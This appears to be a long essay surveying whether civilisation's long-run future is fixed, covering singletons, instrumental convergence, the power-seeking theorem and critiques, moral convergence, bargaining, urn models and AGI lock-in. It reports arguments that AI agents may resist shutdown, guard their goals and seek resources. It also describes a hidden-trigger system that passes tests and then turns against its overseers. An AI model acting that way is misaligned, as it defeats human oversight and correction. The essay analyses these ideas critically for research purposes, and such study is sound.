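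A singleton could ban wasteful races or change which types prosper. In the numerical example, a tax that cancelled the faster type's 1% advantage would keep that type at 0.1% indefinitely. Bostrom (1998) wrote in an email that Hanson's race was incompatible with a singleton because the race would be wasteful for the world as a whole. He added that a singleton need not have a single mind, and that the concept doesn't specify what purpose a singleton's efficiency would serve.

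Hanson (2008) likewise argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Animals coordinate only locally, within a body or a tribe, which is why biologists can predict so much from physical limits and selection. If our descendants coordinate on a large scale, their behavior will depend much more on their decisions.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the growth of human organisation from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. He also thinks one group might gain a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology and use it to stop others from catching up. Better surveillance and lie detection could make a singleton easier to create, while cryptography could make it harder. These points are suggestive, but the historical trend comes from one planet, includes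 many empires that broke up, and has not yet produced a singleton.

An essay in the magazine Palladium argues that no singleton could last. A value system changes the world until its own concepts no longer fit it, as Americans have found with the eighteenth-century idea of liberty. Any large system also has to divide its work among parts, such as armies, industries and intelligence agencies, which develop conflicting interests even if they agree on ultimate values. An outside enemy can force such factions to cooperate, but a singleton has none. The essay also argues from mathematical results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and from the failure of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to design an agent that would provably keep its values.

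The argument about factions is stronger than the one from Gödel's theorems. Those theorems limit what a formal system can prove, including about itself, but an institution can last a long time without a proof that it will. Factions, though, are a problem mainly for a machine with one unified will. Bostrom allows a singleton to contain many different agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and they can disagree without destroying it if none of them can overthrow the top level. If the essay is right anyway, the singleton breaks up, competition resumes, and selection follows.

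Every future with a singleton would have the same structure of power. But a republic and a paperclip-making machine could both be singletons, so these futures would be alike only at a very coarse level of description.

### Similar plans for different goals

An agent with no rivals might still behave much like other agents because the same things are useful to it. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems will probably have certain "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because people can have a reason to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.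 The means he lists are survival, keeping one's goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

The argument about resources applies even to machines with limited goals. A machine whose goals concerned only its home planet could still use matter from other stars to build defences around the planet, or computers to work out how best to run it. A machine whose goal was to have exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking the count. Each check would be worth less than the last but still worth something, and the machine might have no better use for its resources. Once self-replicating probes exist, a single successful launch could start the settlement of much of the observable universe, so even a slight benefit might justify the launch.

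Bostrom adds, however, that an agent without easy space travel may find that expansion isn't worth the resources, and one that starts late may find that others have taken everything. He says nobody yet fully understands how a superintelligence's reasons to expand change if it suspects it has powerful rivals. He also says more intelligence isn't always worth having. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain.

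### A theorem about power

Alexander Turner and four colleagues proved a formal result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which preceded Turner and Tadepalli's work on retargetable decision-makers. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) explains the result and criticises the conclusions people draw from it.

The theorem concerns an agent in a world with a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. The agent always acts so as to get the highest total reward, but a reward one step later counts for only γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. The *power* of a state s is

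Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state has a lot of power if an agent starting there could do well on many different goals.

In one example, the agent can shut itself down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can't reverse its choice. The right room has two states beyond the entrance, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left room is the same except that the agent can't stay in one of the two states. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1 and the agent is extremely patient, the power of shutdown is 0.50, the left room's is about 0.58 and the right room's is about 0.67.

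Turner and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't depend on this way of drawing the rewards. Suppose the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another. Then at least as many ways of reshuffling the rewards among the states give the first state more power than the other as give it less. They also prove that actions leading to more options tend to be optimal in the same sense, provided that no other action leads to the regions in question. Shutdown offers a single future, so most reshuffles make it a poor choice.

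They then conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around. This goes beyond what they prove, and Thorstad thinks the gap is large. He separates three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

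Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Power in the theorem's sense is also compatible with kindness, since more of it would help an agent that wanted to save the whales.

In his cleverest objection, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. Suppose a patient agent can end up in shutdown or in one of three other states. If we reshuffle four different rewards among these states, shutdown is best a quarter of the time. If we replace shutdown with 97 Dreamland states and reshuffle 100 different rewards, the agent ends up counting sheep in 97% of the reshuffles. If we accept this result, adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make machines harmless. One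 could reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but that means giving up counting states, which was the reason to expect agents to resist shutdown.

The theorem's answer depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world, which is a serious problem for using it to make predictions. Bostrom's informal argument doesn't rely on counting in this way, because a machine whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to avoid being switched off, however many ways there are to switch it off.

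Thorstad also doubts that an agent could easily have had the reshuffled rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it is not just luck that these values aren't reversed. He also argues that even a superintelligence with imperfect moral learning would conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That is more doubtful, because much of the disagreement is about whether training gives machines such moral concerns. He reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, said it would not give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, but an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the power to act.

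Thorstad reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a related conclusion, that we can't show that machines will seek power in a troubling way without saying more about what they want. Gallow agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humans might close options off by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A tendency to preserve options is also weaker than a tendency to make them as secure as possible.

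These criticisms don't refute the modest version of instrumental convergence. Nearly any goal that extends far into the future gives an agent some reason to seek survival and resources, and how far it pursues them depends on what else it cares about.

### The same means, different ends

Even the strongest version of the argument would not make agents with different goals produce the same end state. A singleton that wanted paperclips and one that wanted happy people might spread through space in the same way. But resources are only useful to an agent if it eventually uses them for something, and the two futures would differ from then on.

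The two futures would stay alike only if agents never began using their resources for their final goals. That could happen if every agent had to put everything it had into expansion and defence forever. Shared means can therefore produce a shared end state if competition is both fierce and permanent. A secure singleton would not have to compete this way, and neither would a group of rivals who could each defend what they held.

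### Where technology leads

Technology might lead civilisations towards the same state even if their goals differ. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2007) proposes the *technological completion conjecture*: if research and development never effectively stop, civilisation will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions may change the order and timing, but a neglected technology gets easier to develop as knowledge and instruments improve, until even a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture is compatible with the view that, if history were rerun, a slow trickle of invention might have replaced the Industrial Revolution.

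Useful knowledge has tended to accumulate from one generation to the next, although some regions have stagnated or gone backwards for long periods. This is stronger evidence that technology generally advances than that every possible technology will be developed. Bostrom says the conjecture would be false if some physically possible technology remained too difficult to develop however long people worked on it, or if people could develop one but never did.

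Bostrom gives several reasons why a singleton might choose not to develop a technology: it might be too expensive, conflict with the singleton's values, or help rebels. Competitors are less free to abstain, because a rival may develop it anyway. Strong competition therefore makes civilisations more likely to end up with the same capabilities.

Civilisations that develop the same technologies may not use them in the same way, or at all. For example, a civilisation that could create any kind of mind might decide to create none. Bostrom says the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, laws, cultures, individual choices and chance.

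The futurist John Smart argues in *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012) that every sufficiently advanced civilisation develops towards denser, faster and more efficient computation on ever smaller scales, and ends up somewhere resembling a black hole. He attributes this shared end state to development, which passes through predictable stages, as when genetically identical twins grow up looking alike. He thinks the universe also evolves, in varied and unpredictable ways.

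Smart relies partly on the long trend towards smaller and more efficient technology. The trend is real, but he extends it far beyond anything engineers have built. The analogy with embryonic development is weaker. Embryos grow predictably because natural selection shaped their genes over a huge number of generations, and nobody has found anything that has done the same for civilisations.

Smart also thinks his hypothesis would explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens: they would have turned inward. However, Hanson explains the same silence with colonists who rushed outward and left little behind, and he notes that there is nothing to explain if civilisations that spread are extremely rare. Bostrom's point about resources is also a problem for Smart, because even a civilisation that lived entirely inside one small, dense computer could use matter from other stars to protect it. Every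 such civilisation would need a reason not to collect that matter. Even if all civilisations did end up in such computers, they could use the computers for different things.

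## Would reflective minds come to agree on what to pursue?

Civilisations with the same technology would use it in the same way if they came to want the same things. Careful thought might bring them to this agreement, or close to it, in three ways. There might be moral facts that motivate anyone who discovers them, including machines and aliens. Humans might have enough psychology in common to agree with one another after long reflection, even if other kinds of mind did not. Or agents might keep disagreeing but strike bargains, and so behave alike.

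MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, consider a demanding kind of agreement, in which most people with power come to understand accurately what makes the future good and want to bring that future about. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. Their full case against expecting it is in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for their research group, Forethought. By motivation they mean a wish to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who would keep fighting poverty even if she learned that something else mattered more doesn't have this motivation.

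Whether reflective minds are right matters a great deal for how good the future is, but not for whether it is fixed. If they all became convinced of the same mistake and acted on it, the outcome would be just as fixed as if they had all found the truth.

### Facts that move whoever finds them

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) contrasts Hume's view that a fully rational agent can value anything with Kant's view that some values are more rational than others. Chalmers mostly works from Hume's view, but he notes that a Kantian view could have significant consequences for the singularity. If Kant was right, making machines more rational might also push their values in a particular direction.

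Better reasoning would lead minds to agree on what to pursue only if it led them to the same moral truth and finding that truth changed what they pursued. The first condition is believable because people from very different cultures agree on mathematical facts, such as that there are infinitely many primes. But accepting this fact doesn't require them to want anything in particular.

An article on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) suggests that superintelligences trying to understand the universe might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and that this knowledge might transform the desires of every rational agent. Machines that can reprogram themselves might change more thoroughly than people would. A purpose that every rational agent embraced might have no place for humans, although the article calls it tempting to assume that such machines would be friendly to us.

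Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs necessarily motivate people. *Internalists* think that anyone who sincerely believes stealing is wrong must be at least somewhat averse to stealing. *Externalists* think a person could believe it and not care. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that convergence is doubtful either way. If internalism is true, people may avoid learning moral facts that would make them act against their own interests, as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. If externalism is true, everyone might learn the facts and do nothing about them. Both risks are greater if the correct morality is very strange, which they think likely if moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks.

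Bostrom's argument about goal-content integrity implies that a machine would also have a reason to avoid moral reflection if it expected reflection to replace its final goals. A machine that did not foresee this might change its goals by accident, for example while studying ethics only to predict human behaviour.

Value may be easier to detect than this suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the view that goodness is a property of conscious experiences and that we notice it directly, so having a good experience makes us more likely to believe that it is good. Beings who tried many experiences might then come to value the same ones without argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in this view but advise against confidence in it. The view would not apply to machines that have no experiences. Even conscious beings might be unable to try the best experiences, just as a bat can't find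 out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat.

### What people would want if they knew more

Humans could come to agree without moral facts of this kind if reflection brought out the psychology they share. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should begin by working out what humanity would want under better conditions.

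His simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is actually in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. A superintelligence would extrapolate much further, to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky describes the results with four terms:

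- *Spread* is how unpredictable an extrapolated volition is. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can work out, his volition has spread.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred is muddled if he wouldn't want the banana once he had it but would complain if he didn't get it.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person as he is now.
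- *Coherence* is strong agreement among many people's volitions, when these have little spread or muddle and nobody strongly disagrees.

Spread is uncertainty about what people would want on reflection, which is different from disagreement between them. If everyone's considered wishes were perfectly predictable but all different, there would be no spread and no coherence. Anyone who could extrapolate those wishes could foresee such a world, although its people would never agree.

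Coherence also differs from a majority vote, because a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%. Yudkowsky wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we couldn't understand. The system might then stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it shouldn't urge everyone to fill their lives with them. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to fail visibly and safely if humanity's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate.

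Yudkowsky was proposing a design, and he didn't predict that people's wishes would cohere on everything. He thought it quite unlikely that there was one grand moral theory for everyone to discover. He also worried that perhaps only 20% of people would become kind when extrapolated, in which case the other 80% might vote to exclude them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, has the system act only where most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree. For instance, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about much else.

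A participant in *CEV*, a forum discussion of the proposal, objected that coherence gets harder to reach the further we extrapolate, because people's ideals differ more than their everyday wishes do. They suggested first finding what humanity agrees on and then extrapolating from that. This would give the extrapolation a common starting point, but the result could depend on what people happened to agree on when it began.

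If people agree more easily on what to avoid than on what to create, reflection might rule out some outcomes but leave many others possible.

### Walking in different directions

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people's existing agreement on the value of things like health, wealth and freedom reveals little about their final goals, because these things are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support better hospitals. With enough technology, the first might want beings in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences to satisfy, which the second would regard as a terrible waste.

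People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church once endorsed polygamy, but the US government put it under heavy pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation that led it to prohibit the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The pressure changed what people did first and what they believed later. Such pressure might weaken in a future where groups need less from each other.

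MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot must still be close together after walking ten metres, but after 100 miles a small difference in direction can leave them far apart. If each person's views change in independent random steps, the typical distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so reflecting for a hundred times as long leaves them ten times as far apart.

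This assumes that nothing pulls the walkers together. Suppose arguments draw each view towards some point with strength *k*, while random influences of size σ push it around. In one dimension, if the arguments draw two views towards the same point, the typical distance between them stops growing at σ/√*k*. If the arguments draw them towards different points, the gap between those points remains however strong the pull is. The walk shows what divergence would look like, but not whether reflection has such a pull.

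Moral values have converged in some ways, but reflection may not be the cause. As societies have grown richer, surveys have found a general shift towards secular values and self-expression, and even most dictatorships now claim to be democratic. The Forethought essay suggests that liberal values may have spread because of which countries industrialised first and which won the wars, because these values suit economies that depend on human labour, or because trade rewards conformity. None of these causes would keep pushing values in the same direction after machines had taken over the work. Moral progress has also relied heavily on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and designers might make digital minds that never complain.

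If there are no independent moral facts, MacAskill and Moorhouse think the main obstacle to agreement is the number of questions that reflection leaves open, which they call *free parameters*. Two people who want to maximise pleasure must still agree on what pleasure is, which experiences have the most of it and what sort of brain or computer produces it most efficiently. People who also value knowledge, beauty or equality must agree on how to trade these against pleasure. If two people had an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each of ten such questions, they would agree on all ten only about 11% of the time.

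This is a strong argument against agreement on a precise goal, but a weaker one against agreement on a range of acceptable futures. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument requires a precise goal because they assume that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse acknowledges that some people would be easier to satisfy. Someone might consider the future great if her own part of it went as she wished and the rest contained nothing she found morally repugnant, so two such people could both be content despite disagreeing about nearly everything.

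The Forethought essay distinguishes three possibilities: almost no convergence between beings with different preferences, convergence among humans but generally not with aliens and AIs, and broad convergence that includes many of all three. MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence among humans alone is less plausible than people suppose. Shared human preferences are too vague to pick out a narrow target, so something about the world itself would have to lead people to agree, and it might lead other minds to agree as well. But if the target is described more broadly, a shared dislike of pain or loneliness might be enough for humans to agree where machines would not. Chalmers expects emulations of human brains to have the same basic values as the people they copy, although they might care more about other emulations than the rest of us do.

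### Would advice, wealth or persuasion help?

Superintelligent advisers could correct the factual errors and faulty reasoning that may cause much moral disagreement. Each person might run billions of simulated reflections, some lasting the equivalent of millions of years. But people would also have to act on the results. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, most people would buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after ages of thought, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger.

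Wealth might help, because people can satisfy most selfish wants fairly cheaply and could spend the rest on others. So far the evidence for this is poor. The Forethought essay estimates that billionaires hold around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or 6% of that return. Technology may also create selfish wants that can never be satisfied, such as a desire to collect galaxies.

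In the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, the reader OscarD argued that a minority who sincerely look for moral truth could gradually persuade everyone else. Moorhouse called this a good point but worried that other ideas might spread more easily than true ones. OscarD answered that the minority's efforts would still help if an idea's truth had no connection with how well it spread, and would fail only if true ideas tended to spread less easily than others. That seems right if the minority have enough time and agree among themselves, but the free parameters make their agreement uncertain too.

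*The Last Step*, a reply on a personal website, proposes a different constraint: physics determines which forms of organised complexity last, so some value systems destroy themselves whatever anyone thinks of them. This could rule out some end states, but it gives no reason to think only one value system would survive.

### How the route can decide the result

Reflection could also be path dependent. Parfit found a set of claims about population that are each plausible but can't all be true. Here is a version of them:

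- Adding people with lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, leaves the world at least as good.
- Making a population equal, while raising both its total and its average wellbeing, makes the world better.
- A small population of very happy people is better than a much larger one whose lives are worth living but much less happy.

Suppose two people each accept a claim when they hear a good argument for it, unless it conflicts with what they have already accepted. One first accepts the claims about adding people and about equality, so she rejects the claim about the small, happy population. The other first accepts the claims about the small population and the harmlessness of adding people, and so rejects the claim about equality. They have heard the same arguments and made no logical mistake, but they would create different worlds.

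A superintelligence could work out what a person would conclude after hearing the arguments in every possible order. If nearly all orders led to the same view, that would be good evidence of convergence. If they didn't, the person would need a rule for combining the answers, and someone with a different rule might reach a different conclusion. People would also have to decide how much weight to give their intuitions against a simple theory, and how far they were willing to move from their present views.

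Yudkowsky recognised this problem in his own proposal. Programmers must supply a first definition of volition, which people's extrapolated wishes can then improve. Different first definitions might lead to different attractors, each best by its own standard, or they might all lead to essentially the same place. He didn't know which, and would accept several endpoints as long as people ended up somewhere good to live.

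Some changes would also prevent later ones. Yudkowsky rejected starting with a separate extrapolation for each individual because separate wishes could not rewrite the rules for how individuals interact. He argued that a collective process could later choose to become an individual one, but not the reverse. A person who edited out her capacity for doubt would be making a similarly irreversible change. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some ideas might be so catchy that merely considering them leads people to adopt them and then resist any further change. Reflection would still reach an end point, but that end point would depend on what the person encountered first.

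### Bargains between minds that disagree

If groups don't come to agree, they could still make what philosophers call *moral trades*. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob might start recycling in exchange for Annie no longer littering, and both would think the world had improved.

The gains could be much larger in space. Suppose one group wants a pleasant, familiar society in the Milky Way, and another wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. If each starts with half of every galaxy, the first group can trade its share of all the other galaxies for the rest of the Milky Way. Each group then goes from having half of what it wanted to having all or nearly all of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think partial agreement followed by trade is the most likely way to reach a nearly ideal future. Superintelligent negotiators could find such bargains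 with little effort and write contracts that nobody could break.

Trade helps much less when both groups' goals are *linear* in resources, so that twice the resources are always worth twice as much to them. If two such groups want incompatible things and value all resources alike, whatever one gains the other loses. Both can gain only by finding a use of resources that serves both goals, such as creating beings who are both blissful and wise. If that use gives each group a fraction *h* of the value of its own favourite use, devoting everything to it beats an even split only when *h* is above one half. Similar values can make mutual gains harder to find. Two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

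Bargains also preserve differences in power. A standard model by the mathematician John Nash selects the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. Suppose two groups with linear goals divide one unit of resources, and would get *a* and *b* if talks failed. The first then receives

(1 + *a* − *b*)/2.

Two groups dividing one unit split it equally if neither would get anything without a deal. If the first could secure 0.4 alone and the second nothing, the first receives 0.7. Two civilisations with the same mixture of values could therefore reach quite different bargains if a group was stronger in one than in the other when they negotiated. The date of the bargain also matters, because people may settle for modest things while they are poor but value each extra unit of resources as much as the last once they are rich.

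The same formula applies to threats. If the first group credibly threatens to do something as bad for the second as losing 0.4 units, *b* becomes −0.4 and the first group again receives 0.7, although it has contributed nothing. For example, someone who cares about animals might have to pay a person who threatens to torture animals. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

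Some threats might also be carried out. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that using even a small fraction of resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the future's value if bad things count for more than good ones or take fewer resources to produce. If society could prevent such threats, they think compromise would fall short only for linear views. They say they haven't studied threats in depth, and that researchers publish little on them because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. It is also unclear whether every group would agree to a law against threats.

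The result of bargaining depends more on chance when fewer people hold power. OscarD pointed out that choosing a smaller group of rulers at random leaves a view's average share of power unchanged but makes that share vary more. If 1% of people would hold some view after reflection, there is about a 90% chance that none of ten randomly chosen rulers would hold it. In the remaining cases, its supporters would have at least a tenth of the power. Among a million rulers, they would almost always have about 1%, which might be enough to get most of what they want through bargaining if everyone else would have to give up little.

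Agents might even cooperate without ever meeting. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* starts from the idea that a big enough universe contains many agents who reason much as you do but have different goals. If you help with goals like theirs where you are, that is evidence that they are helping with yours where they are, although neither side can affect the other. Suppose helping sets your own goals back by *c*, each distant agent's help advances them by *b*, and your decision to help raises by *q* the probability that each of *n* such agents helps. Helping then looks worthwhile if *nqb* is greater than *c*. If many agents reasoned this way, they might all pursue a similar compromise between their goals, and so act alike even where a single power ruled. The argument requires a large universe and a decision theory that counts such evidence as a reason to act, which many philosophers reject.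 Each agent would also have to guess what the others want, and for minds very unlike ours *q* might be close to zero.

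## Can the outcome be open now and fixed later?

If reflection and bargaining don't lead every civilisation to the same result, the outcome may depend on whose values are in force when machines become able to reshape the world. In the 1998 debate about Vinge's essay, Bostrom turned this idea into a prediction, the *track hypothesis*. He began with the values that many of the most influential people might plausibly hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value defines an attractor, the state of the world that contains as much as possible of what is valued. For someone who values only pleasure, the attractor would be a region of space in which all matter is used to produce pleasure. Bostrom expected the world to enter a "track" that leads to one of these states and follow it to the end.

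If there are five such values, the hypothesis allows only five end states. A close election or one leader's illness could still decide which one the world reaches.

Bostrom had two reasons to expect the world to stay on its track. Advanced technology would give the winners great power to shape the world as they wished, and a superintelligence wouldn't abandon its most basic values merely because it was intelligent. He is less convincing about the number of tracks. He allowed that a serious mistake could give a machine values nobody intended, and there are far more ways to make such a mistake than there are popular values. The hypothesis also describes one value winning outright. If several groups struck a bargain instead, each way of dividing resources between them could lead to a different end state.

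### Three urns

A simple model shows how an outcome can start open and become fixed, and how this differs from an outcome that was fixed all along. Three urns each hold one red and one blue ball. At every step, someone draws a ball at random from each urn, puts it back and adds a new ball. The urns differ only in the rule for choosing the new ball's colour. The outcome is the share of red balls in the long run.

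In the *copying urn*, each new ball has the same colour as the ball just drawn. The share of red swings at first and then settles, because one more ball hardly changes the proportions once the urn holds many. It can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and at the start every value is equally likely. The variance of the final share, which measures how spread out the possible values are, is 1/12, or about 0.083.

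Now suppose eight of the first ten draws are red. The urn holds nine red balls and three blue ones, and the final share has an expected value of 0.75 and a variance of

(9 × 3) / (12² × 13) ≈ 0.014.

The first ten draws remove more than 80% of the variance, although the rule never changes and no single draw is decisive. After *n* draws, the remaining variance averages 1/[6(*n* + 2)], so the first draw removes a third of the original variance and the eleventh only about 1%.

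In the *majority urn*, someone draws a ball three times, returning it each time, and then adds a ball of whichever colour came up more often. If the share of red is *x*, the new ball is red with probability 3*x*² − 2*x*³. When 75% of the balls are red, the new ball has an 84% chance of being red, so red's lead tends to grow. In the long run the urn becomes almost entirely red or almost entirely blue, and at the start both outcomes are equally likely. The majority urn has fewer possible end states than the copying urn, but they are further apart, so the variance of the final share is three times as large, at 0.25. The track hypothesis describes a world that behaves like the majority urn.

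In the *balancing urn*, each new ball has the opposite colour to the ball just drawn. The share of red always approaches one half, so the outcome is fixed before the first draw, although chance affects the path to it. Eight reds in ten draws would leave three red balls and nine blue ones. Blue draws would then be more likely, and each would add a red ball, so by the time the urn held 100 balls, the expected share of red would be back to 49.7%.

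The economist W. Brian Arthur used models of this family in the 1980s to study *increasing returns*, which arise when a product becomes more attractive as more people use it. *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns* (Franchini and Balzan, 2022) describes a version in which each new customer asks an odd number of earlier customers what they bought and copies the majority. With two products and an unlimited supply of customers, one product takes the whole market with probability 1. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), a review of the general model, credits Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski as one of three groups that discovered it independently. Their later paper, *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (1987), observed that self-reinforcing systems typically have many possible outcomes, and that early random fluctuations determine which one occurs.

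*History Matters*, an article on competition between technical standards, notes that the urn model is limited because it leaves out firms' efforts to win. A real firm can cut its prices to gain customers. A government or a machine with an early lead could do more, because it could change the rule that decides who gains next. It might turn a copying urn into a majority urn, or stop the draws altogether.

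### Making values last

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine an institution run by AI systems and consider what might stop it from pursuing its founders' aims for millions of years.

The institution would need a good record of those aims. Writing preserves rather little, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. An institution with AGI could store whole minds, such as emulations of the founders' brains or AI systems that had discussed with the founders at length how to apply their principles to awkward cases. Whenever the meaning of "preserving democracy" became unclear, the institution could start up a fresh copy of one of these minds and ask it.

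The stored data would also have to survive. Suppose each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of flipping before the next repair, and the repair sets every copy to the majority value. With three copies, the chance of a wrong result is about 0.03%. With eleven, it is about one in two billion. The institution could also protect its calculations by running each step on several machines and keeping the most common answer. For a calculation with *w* steps, the total work grows roughly in proportion to *w* log *w*, which is manageable even when *w* is huge. Errors would not be independent if a single disaster, such as a meteor strike, damaged all the copies, so the institution would keep copies in many places.

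None of this prevents value drift, because a system can change its goals while all its hardware works perfectly. An AI that acts in the world has to keep learning. If its goals are spread across many habits of thought, as human goals seem to be, learning something new might shift them. The concepts in which it expresses a goal might also change their meaning. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest several checks:

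- The institution could often reset its systems to a state that it had tested thoroughly.
- Copies that knew less about a subject could supervise those that had studied it, and object if the conclusions broke a rule they never wanted broken.
- For important decisions, many fresh copies could hear the evidence in different orders and then compare their judgements.
- If some argument kept producing disagreement, the institution could refuse to think about it, and could even halt philosophy or technology altogether.

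The hardest case for these checks is a system that behaves well in every test and waits for a signal its testers can't produce. For example, it might turn against the institution only when it sees the factors of an enormous number that nobody has yet factorised. The testers could place it under supervision whenever an unprecedented input arrived, or inspect its internal computations for signs of such a plan. Inspection would require computations that people or other machines can interpret, and it is uncertain how far that will be possible.

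The claim that almost any values could last has an important exception. If moral reflection leads all minds to the same view, an institution could preserve a different view only by refusing to reflect. The three authors accept this, and say their claim would then apply only to institutions that barred inquiry into part of philosophy.

Finally, the institution would have to survive disasters and enemies. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight and killing plants, but machines running on nuclear power need neither. Past governments have often fallen because another state invaded, a leader died, a new technology favoured different values, or soldiers changed sides. A world government with loyal AI systems would have no foreign rivals and wouldn't depend on human soldiers. It could also assign an AI to watch every person. According to *AGI and Lock-in*,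 renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and technical progress would make it much cheaper. Some threats would remain, since alien civilisations might be stronger and usable energy would eventually run out. *AGI and Lock-in* also leaves open whether a computer attack could do more damage in a world with one centre of power.

They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less certain about aligning AI systems and preventing drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. But the defence argument starts with an institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically, so it explains how an outcome could stay fixed without addressing how likely anyone is to reach that position.

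The authors don't claim that lock-in is probable, that it would be possible as soon as AGI exists, or that people will learn to align AI in time. If people fail, the authors expect misaligned machines to end up in charge, which would be another kind of lock-in. They also don't claim that stability would take much effort. Values might stop changing by default if inventions ran out, people no longer died, AI systems could reliably adopt any goal, and no goal gave its holders a competitive advantage.

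They expect some kind of lock-in eventually, partly because there is a lot of time for it to happen. If a society had a 0.1% chance each year of entering a stable state, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years and a 99.995% chance within 10,000. But this fixes the long-run outcome only if leaving a stable state is much harder than entering one. If a society left such states at the same rate as it entered them, it would spend half its time outside them in the long run.

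### Could this century decide it?

MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that many of the conditions for lasting influence could arrive within a few decades. He expects AGI to speed up technical progress so much that developments that would otherwise be centuries apart may come in quick succession.

Some of these developments would give people more control over the future. An AGI could enforce a constitution and check its interpretation against a stored copy of its original self, as if American judges could ask James Madison what he meant. Rival countries could make a permanent treaty if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it. Rulers might stop dying or make copies of themselves, and MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People could choose the values of the minds they create, so a dictator could create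 citizens who all sincerely supported him and would not need to spy on them. People could also edit their own minds, and a religious zealot might make his faith immune to any evidence.

Other developments would remove the disturbances that have upset past plans. A society that had already invented everything would face no surprises from new technology, and superintelligent planners would make fewer mistakes. A single dominant power would have no outside competitors. If defence was much easier than attack, whoever first claimed a star system might hold it for ever. MacAskill estimates that sending probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. People might therefore divide up the stars quite soon after an intelligence explosion.

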